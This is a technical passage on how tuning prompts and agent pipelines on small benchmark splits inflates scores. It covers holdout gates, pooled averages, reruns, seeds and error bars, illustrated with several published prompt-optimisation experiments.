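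The runs with seeds 7 and 23 provide the cleanest evidence that the program found real improvements. In both, only one candidate reached the gate, so no earlier gate result could have influenced it. The gains of 8 and 5 points are therefore close to fair estimates, although each is based on only 100 questions. The 8-point gain was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.039), but not after correcting for the five runs. The 10-point gain with seed 5 has a lower p-value (0.006), but it came after four accepted changes, which the test doesn't account for.

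When a language model writes rules from failed questions, the new rules can break answers that were correct. This happened even in the clean run with seed 7, where the accepted prompt fixed ten gate answers and broke two. One of the two questions it broke asked how many times the user had worn a pair of shoes. The benchmark labels this question a "knowledge update", and the new prompt told the model always to use the most recent value for such questions. The model should have counted the occasions instead.

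The run with seed 101 accepted six changes and ended only one point above the original, with seven answers fixed and six broken. Five of the changes were to the prompt, and their recorded gains on the gate were 1, 7, 9, 0 and 1 points. Nakajima blames the lenient acceptance rule and the lack of a rule for stopping when progress ends. Nakajima reports the final result rather than the 9-point peak, since choosing the peak afterwards would have meant selecting again on the same scores.

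It is not quite clear what those five gains measure, but they make more sense as comparisons with the original pipeline. For seeds 5 and 101, the fixes and breaks recorded for the last prompt change are exactly those of the final pipeline against the original. According to Nakajima, each gain instead compares the pipeline with and without the newest change, keeping earlier changes in place, and the score without the newest change stayed near 79% throughout. That would mean that a change that had just gained 9 points did not raise the next starting score. If the gains are comparisons with the original, the fourth prompt change in the run with seed 101 lost about 9 points compared with the third, and was accepted because the pipeline still scored the same as the original.

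Nakajima proposes requiring a gain of about 2 points and stopping when changes no longer bring gains larger than the noise. Nakajima predicts that these rules would have ended the run with seed 101 at its 9-point peak. Both rules are sensible, but the prediction is based on the same 100 gate questions used to devise them, so it needs a test on new runs.

Even with a stricter threshold, the gate stops being a holdout the first time it is used, because its result influences a decision. Every later candidate builds on changes that did well on those 100 questions, even if nobody has read the questions. Nakajima acknowledges this and suggests testing the final pipeline on a third split not used in either step.

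Suppose, as in the hill-climbing calculation, that each useless edit changes 8% of the answers, which is 8 of the 100 on this gate. Keeping only the edits that raise the gate score then adds 1.1 points of bias per attempt on average, compared with 1.5 on 50 questions. Six attempts would add about 6.6 points without saturation. Checking the edits on the tuning questions first removes some useless ones, but those that pass are no less likely to raise the gate score by chance.

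In the running example, the same thing would happen if the developer used split 1 to write edits and split 2 to decide which to keep. Split 2 would give a nearly fair score for the first edit and a less reliable one after each further decision.

### Why large benchmarks held up better

Two studies from 2019 are the main evidence against worrying about adaptive reuse. Researchers had tuned their models on the best-known test sets in machine learning for years, which by the reasoning above should have made those test sets useless long ago. The studies looked for this effect and found little of it.

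In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. The new sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. These drops at first look like severe overfitting.

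But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the best models lost less than the older ones. On ImageNet, the 2012 model AlexNet lost 12.5 points, falling from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the highest scorer lost 10.7, falling from 82.9% to 72.2%. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. If years of tuning had mainly fitted the old images, later models should have gained less on new images than on old ones. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. They recovered almost the original ImageNet accuracies when they used only the easiest new images.

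This method cannot fully separate overfitting from a change in difficulty. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, mostly avoided this problem by using 120 competitions from the website Kaggle, on many kinds of data. Kaggle divides each test set into a public part and a private part, usually at random. Contestants see their public scores throughout the competition but their private scores only at the end. The difference between the two scores therefore measures how far the contestants have fitted the public part.

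Across the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, most average differences were between −2 and +2 points and centred on zero. Five competitions had larger differences, and all five had either very little test data or a split that was not properly random. In the four of the 34 with the most submissions (up to 35,000), the difference was about 1 point or less even for the top tenth of entries.

These results are good evidence about large test sets. The public parts in the four biggest competitions had between about 3,000 and 530,000 items. In the hill-climbing example, ten useless edits that each change 8% of the answers would gain about 1.1 points on 10,000 items, compared with 15 points on 50 items. Real progress was also much larger than the noise. The best ImageNet model was 26 points ahead of AlexNet, while a 95% confidence interval with 10,000 images extends at most 1 point either way. By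 contrast, a developer tuning a prompt often looks for a gain of 2 or 3 points on a split where a useless edit can easily produce a 4-point gain.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives another reason, which is that the models being compared are similar. As with similar prompts, the luck they share cancels in the comparison. The effect is probably weaker for agent controllers, since even identical runs of an agent can disagree on many tasks, as they did in *WatchPoint*.

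Similarity between versions also cannot make up for a very small split. If two equally accurate versions disagree on a share d of the n items, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(d/n). At d = 8%, the standard error is 4 points with 50 items and 0.28 points with 10,000. To reach 0.28 points with 50 items, the versions would have to disagree on only about one item in 2,500.

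The Kaggle contestants also had less information than most prompt developers. They had the test items without the correct answers, and they learned only an overall score for each submission. A developer who reads failed questions next to the correct answers can write a rule for each question, as happened with the wedding example in Nakajima's early run.

Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against this kind of overfitting. One of the five competitions with large differences had a public part of only 90 items, and two others had private parts of 100 and 209. Roelofs and colleagues treat these three as outliers rather than examples of overfitting, partly because scores on so few items are noisy even without overfitting. This is fair for a study of typical competitions, but it sets aside the cases closest in size to a split of 50 or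 100 questions.

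## Averages that include the tuned splits

Suppose the developer in the running example finishes tuning on splits 1, 2 and 3 with winning scores of 80%, 78% and 76%. The frozen pipeline then scores 70% and 68% on splits 4 and 5. The mean of the two holdout scores is 69%, and the mean of all five scores is 74.4%. The second figure uses all 250 questions, but it is a pooled average, which mixes pilot splits with holdout splits, so it keeps part of the optimistic bias from tuning.

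How much it keeps is simple arithmetic. Let there be S splits of equal size, of which the developer tuned on t. Each tuned score is too high by b on average, because the developer used it to pick the winner and to guide later edits. If the pipeline's true accuracy is p, the expected pooled average is (t(p + b) + (S − t)p)/S. This simplifies to p + tb/S, so

optimism of the pooled average = tb/S

In the example, the three pilot scores average 78%, which is 9 points above the holdout mean. If b really is 9 points, the pooled average is too high by 3 × 9/5 = 5.4 points, which is the gap between 74.4% and 69%. If the splits differ in size, the fraction of all items that are in the tuned splits replaces t/S.

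The pooled average also looks more precise than the holdout mean. Its usual 95% interval is about ±5 points, from 69% to 80%, while the interval for the 100 holdout questions is about ±9 points, from 60% to 78%. But the narrower interval is centred on a biased estimate. If the true accuracy is 69% and b is 9 points, the pooled average is too high by about two of its standard errors on average, so its interval misses the true accuracy about half the time instead of 5% of the time.

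*A Utility Score Framework for Dose Optimization Studies with Binary Efficacy-Safety Endpoints* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for cancer trials that compare two doses and then test the better-looking one on new patients. In one set of simulations, both doses had a response rate of 40%, and the chosen dose had 200 patients in total. The pooled response rate was 0.86 percentage points too high when 40 of those patients came from the comparison stage, and 1.36 points too high when 100 did. The larger comparison stage reduced the bias in the chosen dose's estimate from that stage from about 4.3 to 2.7 points, but its patients made up half of the pooled data instead of a fifth. Even biases of this size matter, because across all 24 scenarios a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 2.5% had an actual rate of 4.6% on average.

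Including the tuned questions inflates an average only slightly when they are a small share of the benchmark. In *VHarness-SRSI*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) had a program tune the harness of a video question-answering agent on 450 of a benchmark's 2,700 questions. In one run, the tuned harness scored 74.7% on those questions and 68.4% on the other 2,250. An average over all 2,700 would be about 1 point above the held-out score.

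Many datasets are too small for such a division. Sowietzki and colleagues developed their controller on 39 of the 89 tasks in the benchmark Terminal-Bench and reported results on the other 50. An average over all 89 would have kept 44% of any optimism in the score on the 39 development tasks. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for a translation benchmark, assigns 420 items to development and 180 to a blind set, and lets users compute a score on either part or on all 600. The score on all 600 would keep 70% of any optimism in the development score.

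### Logged scores, reruns and reused seeds

The pooled average in the example combines scores that the developer logged during tuning, which come from different versions of the pipeline. The 80% comes from the version that scored highest on split 1, which the developer has since changed twice, so the 74.4% average is not the measured accuracy of any one version.

Real improvement in the pipeline can hide some of the bias in logged scores. Suppose true accuracy was 62% after the first round, 66% after the second and 70% at freezing, and each winning score was 9 points too high. The logged scores would be 71%, 75% and 79%, which are 1, 5 and 9 points above the final pipeline's accuracy. The first is close only because it overstates the accuracy of a weaker pipeline. The pooled average would be 3 points too high instead of 5.4.

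A more careful developer freezes the pipeline and reruns it on all five splits. Every score then comes from the same version, and none is the highest of several attempts. But the developer still chose the prompts and the controller based on how well they did on the questions in splits 1 to 3.

A rerun produces new answers to the same questions, so it can only remove luck in the answers, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls prediction noise. If the developer wrote a rule to correct the answer to a particular question, the rule will probably correct it again.

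Lin and colleagues describe a validation score as the sum of accuracy on new questions, chance, and overfitting to the validation questions. To measure this overfitting, they varied what the program could see while it rewrote the harness. When it could see only which answers were right and some counts, such as the number of video frames used, validation scores averaged 2.0 points above held-out scores. When it could also see the questions, the agent's step-by-step records and the videos, the gap was 3.2 points. Harnesses that people had written without seeing the validation data showed no gap.

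If the developer writes all candidates in advance and chooses by score alone, the part that survives a rerun is easy to estimate. Let r be the correlation between two candidates' results across questions, as before, and let i be the correlation between two runs of the same candidate. The noise that candidates do not share makes up a fraction 1 − r of the variance. Of this, 1 − i is luck with the answers and the remaining i − r is luck with the questions. So

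share of the optimism that survives a rerun = (i − r)/(1 − r)

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured i for several agents by running them up to 64 times on each question. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of tasks that need reasoning and tools, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests answering from several documents. With i = 0.7 and r = 0.6, a quarter of the optimism remains after rerunning. With a steadier pipeline and more similar candidates, such as i = 0.9 and r = 0.8, half remains. Rerunning therefore helps most with erratic agents, and it doesn't remove the optimism that comes from rules fitted to particular questions.

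In a rerun, scores on the earlier pilot splits may be less biased than the score on the last one. The edits that the developer accepts while tuning on splits 2 and 3 also change some answers on split 1, and they are as likely to undo its lucky answers as any others. In the earlier model where each edit redraws nine or ten of 50 answers, each later edit removes about 19% of the remaining luck on split 1. Suppose each round of tuning leaves its own split's score 10 points too high, and the developer accepts three edits per round. At freezing, the score is still 10 points too high on split 3, but only 5.3 points too high on split 2 and 2.8 on split 1. The pooled average is then 3.6 points too high instead of 6.

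This erosion is unreliable. The lucky gains remain if the developer keeps rerunning the old splits and rejects edits that lower their scores. Rules that fix particular questions also keep working unless a later edit removes them.

Developers can also pool results over random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's sequence of random choices. A developer who compares settings on seeds 0 to 4 and then reports the best setting's mean over the same five seeds has tuned on every seed in the average, so t equals S and the full bias from lucky seeds remains.

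This bias can be very large in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and some training runs fail completely. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) used several automatic tuners on a simulated swinging-arm task. With five tuning seeds, one tuner's settings had an average penalty of 79 on those seeds and 465 on ten new ones. Random search had a much smaller gap, with 89 on the tuning seeds and 117 on the new ones. A language-model pipeline with fixed weights has no training run that can fail, so its gaps should be far smaller.

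Sometimes the overlap is only partial. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), one set of experiments used seeds 3407 to 3410 for development and 3407 to 3414 for the held-out evaluation, so half of the evaluation seeds had already been used in development. This matters if the prompts were reused too, but makes little difference with new prompts, because the same random numbers then produce different text.

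*The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks* (2026) uses a cleaner design, with five seeds for all choices and a single run on five others. Scores on new seeds are no longer unbiased once they are used to make a choice. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) retested finalists from two search methods on ten new seeds per task, and all three finalists from one method scored lower than before. The study then used the new scores to pick the winner, and it rightly labels them as selection scores too. Rerunning a prompt or controller with new seeds on the same questions does not remove its fit to those questions.

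### When pooling gives the smaller error

The best argument for pooling is that more questions mean less noise. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I* (Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues, 2021) reviews the same trade-off in clinical trials whose design changes partway through, where unbiased estimates tend to be less precise than biased ones. The usual way to compare them is by mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true value, which equals the squared bias plus the variance.

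Let σ² be the variance of one item's score and n the number of items per split. The holdout mean has no bias, so its mean squared error is σ²/((S − t)n). For the pooled average it is (tb/S)² + σ²/(Sn), if tuned scores are as noisy as the others. The pooled average therefore has the smaller error when

(tb/S)² < σ²/((S − t)n) − σ²/(Sn)

The right-hand side equals σ²t/(S(S − t)n). Multiplying both sides by S²/t² gives

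b² < σ²S/(t(S − t)n)

For S = 5, t = 3, n = 50 and σ² = 0.21, the limit on b² is 0.0035, so b must be below about 6 points. The table gives the typical error as the square root of the mean squared error, in percentage points.

| Optimism per tuned split (b) | Bias of pooled average | Typical error, pooled | Typical error, holdout only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
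| 6 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 9 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| 12 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 4.6 |

The best of ten similar prompts, all written in advance, had an expected optimism of 4.5 points on 50 questions, which is below the 6-point limit. In the more realistic model, ten step-by-step edits exceeded the limit, producing about 10 points. Pooling could therefore give the more accurate figure after light tuning but the less accurate one after heavier tuning.

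The bias b is unknown. The obvious estimate is the pilot mean minus the holdout mean, and its squared standard error is σ²/(tn) + σ²/((S − t)n), which is exactly the limit on b². So pooling has the smaller error only when the bias is smaller than one standard error of its estimate. In the example, the estimate is 9 points with a standard error of 5.9, so the 95% range runs from about −3 to 21 points. That range includes biases for which pooling clearly helps and others for which it makes the error much larger.

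One response is to use the data to choose the weights. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2020), in *Empirical MSE Minimization to Estimate a Scalar Parameter*, combine an unbiased estimate with a more precise but possibly biased one, which gets less weight the further apart the two are. In the example, their formula would give the pooled average 30% of the weight and the holdout mean 70%, for an estimate of 70.6%. They prove that, in large samples, the most this method can reduce mean squared error relative to the unbiased estimate is greater than the most it can increase it. But it can still increase the error when the bias is similar in size to the noise, as it is here.

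The case for pooling is weaker still when the developer reports an improvement rather than an accuracy. Suppose the developer tries ten useless edits on one pilot split, keeps the best and has 100 fresh questions. As calculated earlier, the winner looks about 6 points better than the original on the pilot split. The limit on b is 7.9 points for the winner's accuracy, so pooling would reduce the typical error. But σ² is only about 0.08 for its improvement over the original on the same questions, because the two versions differ on 8% of the answers. This lowers the limit to 4.9 points, so pooling would increase the typical error.

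Spurious improvements of this size do occur. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes tuning prompts for models that check clinical notes. Improvements of five to seven points on the 20 consultations used to accept new prompts did not appear on 47 held-out consultations.

Mean squared error also treats errors in both directions alike and applies to one result at a time. Averaging many results tends to cancel their noise, but not the bias from tuning, which is upward on average. If 20 teams in this developer's position each report a holdout mean, the average of their figures has a standard error of about 1 point. If they instead report pooled averages and b is 9 points, the average of their figures is still 5.4 points too high.

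A bias that all the compared systems share may not change their ranking. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) found significantly inflated scores on every benchmark it examined, but rankings rarely changed when all models had been tuned on the test set. It also notes that comparing a model tuned on the test set with one tuned on separate data is unfair. Comparing a heavily tuned pipeline with an untuned baseline is unfair in the same way.

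Adding more tuned splits does not solve the problem either. With eight pilot splits and the same two holdout splits, the interval narrows to about ±4 points, but the bias of the pooled average rises from 0.6b to 0.8b. Pooling then helps only if b is below 5.1 points, down from 5.9. This limit never falls below 4.6 points, the standard error of the holdout mean, however many pilot splits the developer adds.

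Some genetic studies pool results this way after scanning the genome for variants linked to a disease and retesting the most promising ones on new people. Bowden and Dudbridge (2009), in *Unbiased estimation of odds ratios*, reanalysed ten variants linked to type 1 diabetes. One had an odds ratio of 1.33 in the scan, 1.00 (no effect) in the retest, and 1.10 in the pooled data. In simulations with a fixed set of real associations, pooling sometimes gave a smaller error than the retest alone, but it gave a larger error when they added 300,000 variants with no effect. A search in which most prompt edits do nothing is closer to the second case.

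Some clinical trials pool pilot data. *Acceptance checklist for clinical effectiveness pilot trials* notes that this saves money and has the ethical advantage of using data that patients have already provided. But the conditions are strict. For example, the planned trial in *Does the I-CARE e-learning programme improve primary care physicians' competence* will keep its pilot participants only if the pilot leads to no substantial changes in the procedures or measurements. Pilot splits fail that condition because developers run them in order to change the pipeline.

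### Error bars from the spread of the scores

Some developers calculate an error bar from the spread of the split scores instead of the number of questions. The five scores in the example have a standard deviation of 5.2 points, so the pooled average has a standard error of 5.2/√5 = 2.3 points. This error bar doesn't measure the bias, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the spread unchanged. If the developer had tuned on all five splits and raised every score by 9 points, the error bar would be the same as with no tuning.

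The pilot scores of 80%, 78% and 76% look especially consistent. Their standard deviation is 2 points, although sampling noise on 50 questions is about 6 points. Three scores can be this close by chance, but tuning makes that more likely. The best of several noisy scores varies less than a single score, and a developer who edits until the result looks good enough will stop at a similar score on each split.

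Tuned scores also tend to vary together, because a more persistent developer would probably have raised all three further, and a less persistent one would have raised each of them less. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) gives formulas for K scores with variance v and pairwise correlation r. Their expected sample variance is (1 − r)v, while the true variance of their mean is (1 + (K − 1)r)v/K. With five scores and r = 0.2, an error bar based on the scores' spread is about two thirds as wide as it should be.

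With only a few splits, the spread of their scores gives an unreliable standard error, even if the splits are clean. The holdout scores of 70% and 68% give a standard error of 1 point, but the formula based on 100 questions gives 4.6 points, which is the credible figure.

Repeated runs can produce the same false precision. One formula in Mustahsan and colleagues' paper divides the variance by the number of questions times the number of runs, as if every run used new questions. For 70% accuracy on 50 questions with 64 runs each, it gives a standard error of 0.8 points. Another formula in the paper keeps the variation between questions separate and, with i = 0.6, gives 5.0 points, which is the right order of magnitude for accuracy on new questions.

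Drawing new random splits from the same pool has a similar limit, because the splits overlap. If a developer draws 100 questions at random from 500, puts them back and draws 100 again, the two draws share 20 questions on average. Nakajima, whose five gates came from one pool of this size, notes that they overlap and so do not add up to 500 separate questions. Five such draws contain about 336 different questions on average.

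For one fixed pipeline, an overlap of 20% gives the scores a correlation of 0.2. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) treats K splits with correlation ρ as equivalent to K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent splits. At a correlation of 0.2, five gates are equivalent to about 2.8 independent gates, or about 280 questions. Drawing more gates helps, but the total information can't exceed that of the 500 questions in the pool. Redrawing can still be worthwhile when developers retrain a model for each split, because it averages out some of the random variation from training. In one of that paper's experiments, 20 splits were equivalent to about 16 independent splits, and in another they were equivalent to about 10.

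Ignoring the dependence between splits can make a weak result look certain. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) works through a comparison of two methods on 50 resampled splits, with an average difference of 2.5 points and a standard deviation of 4 points. Treating the splits as independent gives a standard error of 0.57 points and a p-value of 0.00006. A standard correction for overlapping training data raises the standard error to 1.45 points and the p-value to 0.09.

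A new test sample can also be biased if it overlaps with the questions used for tuning. If the developer tunes on 100 of the 500 questions and later draws a new random 100 from the whole pool, about 20 of them will have been used for tuning, so the new score will be too high by about 0.2b.

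## How much of a tuned prompt's gain survives on fresh items

If tuning raises a prompt's score from 70% to 80% on 50 questions, the 10-point gain may not fully carry over to new questions. In experiments that score the same prompts on both tuning items and fresh ones, the share of the gain that remains ranges from none to all. Much of that range is noise because most of the experiments are small, and the rest depends on why the tuning and fresh scores differ.

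### Three causes of a gap

A tuned prompt's gain can shrink on fresh items for three reasons. The first is selection luck, discussed in earlier sections. The second is memorised answers. If the person or program editing the prompt can read the tuning questions and their answers, some of those answers may end up in the prompt. The third is a mismatch between the tuning and test items. If the tuning items are easier, harder or of a different kind, edits that help with one set may do little for the other.

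| Cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Selection luck | Score the original and tuned prompts on new random items from the tuning source | The gain shrinks, and it shrinks less after tuning on a larger split |
| Memorised answers | Delete the answers from the prompt and rescore it | The score falls on the tuning items but not on new ones |
| Mismatched splits | Score the original prompt on both sets | Its scores already differ by more than sampling noise |

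Memorised answers can greatly raise a tuned prompt's score. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had a language model rewrite a prompt for deciding whether a courtroom statement is hearsay. The original prompt got 68.8% of 64 test questions right. Two rounds of rewriting raised this to 73.4% when the rewriting model could not see the test questions, and to 95.3% when it could.

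A mismatch can exist even if the original prompt scores the same on both sets, because the two sets may need different fixes. In *TextReg*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe prompts that keep their gain on held-out items from the same source but lose it on harder or related tasks. They blame long prompts full of narrow rules. In a counting task, for example, "list each item before counting" applies to every question, while a rule that tomatoes count as vegetables applies to very few. Prompts from their optimizer, which filters out narrow rules, scored up to 11.8 points higher on these shifted tasks than prompts from TextGrad, an established method. A loss on shifted tasks matters to anyone who plans to use the prompt on something else, though it is not optimism in the strict sense.

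### An experiment that separates the causes

In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much of a tuned prompt's gain came from memorisation. Their agent searches a fixed collection of news articles and writes a report with citations. It has two prompts, one for planning and assembling the report and one for searching and citing. They used GEPA, the optimizer from Agrawal and colleagues, to rewrite one prompt at a time based on the agent's failures.

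Each report gets a reward between 0 and 1. If its answer is wrong, the reward is 0. Otherwise, the reward is a weighted average of four citation scores: whether the links work (25%), whether the cited pages are relevant (30%), whether they support the claims (30%) and whether the numbering is correct (15%). Language models judge relevance and support.

GEPA learned from 24 training tasks and chose among candidates by their average reward on 24 validation tasks. Lumer and colleagues kept another 500 tasks for the final test. No topic appeared in more than one set, so an answer copied from a training task could not help with a validation or test task.

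In the main run, GEPA wrote six new candidates. The best one raised the validation reward from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 0.202. On the test tasks, it raised the reward from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 (95% interval 0.051 to 0.107). The share of the validation gain that carried over to the test tasks was different in two repeats with other random seeds.

| Run | Gain on 24 validation tasks | Gain on 500 test tasks | Share that survived |
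|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 | 39% |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 | 45% |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 | 76% |
| Mean | 0.213 | 0.107 | 50% |

So the prompts really did improve, but by about half as much as the validation scores suggested.

#### The answer key

Nearly half the words in the first run's winning prompt were a list of training questions with their answers and sources. Memorised answers could not have caused the gap, because the validation tasks covered other topics. This was clear from the design before anyone tested the list, even though the validation reward rose with the memorised share of the prompt across candidates (a correlation of 0.83).

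Lumer and colleagues also ran the original and tuned prompts on the 24 training questions. The tuned prompt raised the reward by 0.090, about as much as on the test tasks, and the share of correct answers stayed at 92%. They conclude that the list produced no gain even on the questions it was copied from.

That is the best reading of the numbers, but 24 questions are too few to establish it. The test results imply that the gain varies from task to task with a standard deviation of about 0.32, so an average over 24 tasks has a standard error of 0.065. The 95% range for the gain on the training questions therefore runs from about −0.04 to 0.22, which includes the validation gain of 0.202. The original prompt had also answered 22 of the 24 questions correctly, leaving only two wrong answers to fix.

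Most of the lasting gain probably came from the prompt's general rules, which were to put the answer first, attach one citation to each claim, check that the page supports the claim, and cite only pages in the collection. With the memorised material removed, the prompt still gained 0.047 on 100 test tasks, compared with 0.083 for the full version, and the difference of 0.036 was within the noise.

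#### Is the remaining gap luck?

Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to selection on a small sample with a noisy judge. They did not test this directly, but their figures allow a rough check. An average over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.058, and the rewards of the original and tuned prompts have a correlation of about 0.38 across tasks. For seven equally good prompts, the expected-maximum formula gives an optimism of about 0.06. The gap between validation gain and test gain was higher, averaging 0.106 over the three runs, but an average of three such gaps has a standard error of at least 0.04, and step-by-step tuning can increase the optimism.

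A mismatch between the sets is a less likely explanation. The original prompt scored 0.672 on the validation tasks, 0.702 on the test tasks and 0.695 on the training questions, so the sets seem about equally difficult.

The evidence that the judge caused the gap is weaker. When Lumer and colleagues rescored the winning prompt on the validation tasks, its component scores implied a reward of 0.85, far above the 0.781 it got on the test. If random variation in the judge's verdicts had caused the gap, rescoring would have removed most of it. In a separate experiment, scoring every report three times during tuning did not shrink the gap, which was 0.049 compared with 0.043 for single scoring.

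The luck was therefore mainly in the choice of the 24 validation tasks, and three of those tasks may account for most of it. In the rescored results, the original prompt got 21 of them right and the tuned prompt got all 24. Because a wrong answer earns no reward, those three tasks added about 0.11 to the average reward. On a sample of 200 test tasks, the share of correct answers rose by only 3 points, which added about 0.03.

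#### What the optimizer could read

Lumer and colleagues also varied the feedback given to the optimizer, with two runs for each version and 120 test tasks. Normally the optimizer received a separate score for each part of the reward and the judge's reasons for the weakest citations. Prompts tuned this way raised the reward by 0.118 on validation and 0.075 on the test. When the optimizer received only one overall number, the reward rose by 0.040 on validation and fell by 0.021 on the test.

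They conclude that detailed feedback makes a gain carry over. The contrast is large enough to take seriously, and it makes sense that an optimizer has trouble writing a useful rule without information about what went wrong. But the fall of 0.021 is smaller than the standard error of about 0.03 for 120 tasks, and one of the two runs found no improved prompt. So it is safer to say that the gain disappeared than that tuning did harm.

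### Smaller measurements

In their main experiment, Mitra and Mahmud used GPT-5 to rewrite prompts for two smaller models, in up to three rounds, on five benchmarks covering law, general knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and privacy. Seventeen runs ended with an edited prompt. These prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on validation sets of 14 to 32 items and 5.2 points on test sets of 30 to 66 items.

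About two thirds of the gain survived, but this estimate is very uncertain. The average loss was 2.7 points, with a standard error of about 2 points because results varied widely across the 17 runs. The true loss could be zero or close to 7 points.

Selection is not the only cause of the loss. From the second round on, GPT-5 could read the validation questions whose outcome had changed, so it could write rules for them. Eight of the runs returned the last prompt, whatever its validation score, and their gain fell from 7.8 points to 3.4. The other nine picked the best-scoring round, and their gain fell less, from 8.0 to 6.7. With so few runs, the difference may be chance, but it gives no sign that picking the best round caused the loss.

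Mitra and Mahmud also counted which answers changed, which helps explain why a large gain can vanish. For one model, the tuned hearsay prompt raised accuracy from 76% to 96% on 25 validation questions. On 49 test questions, it corrected seven answers and broke six, a net gain of one. Those 13 changes are 27% of the test answers. At that rate of change, the measured difference between two equally accurate prompts has a standard error of about 10 points on 25 questions. The 20-point validation gain is therefore only two standard errors, and the optimizer had several chances to produce one that large.

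The changed answers were probably not just run-to-run variation, since rerunning an unchanged prompt on 42 questions from another benchmark altered only one outcome. The new hearsay prompt made the model reason through a six-step legal procedure, which helped on some questions and hurt on others.

Ten further runs on the hearsay task, with the other model, did worse. In five of the ten, GPT-5 received a report of which answers its last edit had fixed or broken. Validation accuracy rose by an average of 4.8 points with the report and 2.4 without it, while test accuracy fell by 5.3 and 5.7 points respectively. All ten runs continued from the same first rewrite and used the same questions, so they are much weaker evidence than ten independent failures would be.

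#### A gain that was never there

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* gives a cleaner test of selection. Models compared a medical note with the transcript of the consultation to find missing facts. The score was the share of pairs in which a model rated a note with a fact removed below the complete note, with half credit for ties. GEPA trained on 45 consultations and selected prompts on 20 others. The researchers set aside another 47 before the search and used them once, at the end.

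For a pipeline that checks one fact at a time, the winning prompt gained 5.2 points on the 20 consultations used for tuning. On the 47 held-out consultations, it scored 2.3 points below the original prompt (95% interval for the change, −7.4 to +2.7). For a model that judges the whole note at once, the held-out change was +0.4 points.

The 5.2-point gain came from eight wins and three losses, a result that chance alone would match or exceed 23% of the time. Even before the held-out test, a simple significance test on the 20 consultations would have shown little reason to believe in the improvement.

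The search ran every candidate with the model's reasoning turned off, which limits the conclusion. A prompt from an earlier search told the model to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, which takes several steps to work through. That prompt scored 54.6% on the held-out pairs without reasoning and 66.9% with it. A search run without reasoning can therefore miss a prompt that works well with it, so a failed search does not prove that no good prompt exists.

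#### Two prompts with the same score

In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), three copies of a model, playing a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, debate whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. An optimizer rewrote their prompts using 24 development examples. The original prompts got 15 of the 24 right. Two rewritten versions, one with a new skeptic prompt and one with a new domain expert prompt, each got 16.

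On 120 held-out examples, the version with the new skeptic scored 59.2%, the one with the new domain expert 50.8%, and the original 53.3%. Neither the 8.3-point gap between the two new versions nor the domain expert version's drop below the original was apparent from the development-set results.

The difference between the two versions is probably real. According to Ji, the new skeptic's version solved every held-out example that any other rewritten version solved. The ten-example gap must therefore come from ten examples that it solved and the other version did not, and a ten-to-none split has a p-value of about 0.002. The size of the difference is less certain, because these were the best and worst of seven rewritten versions and repeated runs of the original differed by about 3.3 points. On a second set of 120 examples, the new skeptic's version beat the original by 5.0 points.

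If two prompts differ on one example in 12, a set of 24 contains two such examples on average, but about one set in eight contains none. A tie on 24 examples is therefore weak evidence that two prompts are equally good.

The original prompts also show why it is better to compare gains than scores. Nobody had tuned them, yet they scored 62.5% on the development set and 53.3% on the held-out set. This drop of 9 points is about what chance would produce with 24 examples, but a researcher who looked only at a tuned prompt's two scores would attribute it to the tuning.

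### A collapse that overfitting does not explain

*MAGE* (Singh, 2026) reports a much larger loss. Singh tuned prompts with a version of GEPA on 30 difficult arithmetic problems and tested them on 50 others. The tuned prompts averaged 34.0% over five runs, while the original prompt scored 62.4%. Singh concludes that the optimizer overfitted the small training set.

An overfitted prompt should do well on the training problems and badly on the test. In the one run with published training scores, GEPA raised training accuracy only from 33.3% to 40.0%, so the tuned prompt did not do well even on the training problems. Its accuracy fell to around 34% on the test, an unremarkable drop for sets of this size.

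Luck does not explain the result either. A prompt that was really 28 points less accurate than the original would need about 35 points of luck to score 7 points higher on 30 problems. That is roughly three standard errors if the two prompts disagreed on 40% of the problems.

Strangely, the original prompt scored 33.3% on the training problems and 62.4% on the test problems. If the sets are random draws from the same source, this difference is about 2.5 standard errors. The test set may have been easier, but that should have raised the tuned prompt's score too, unless tuning had specifically damaged its performance on easy problems.

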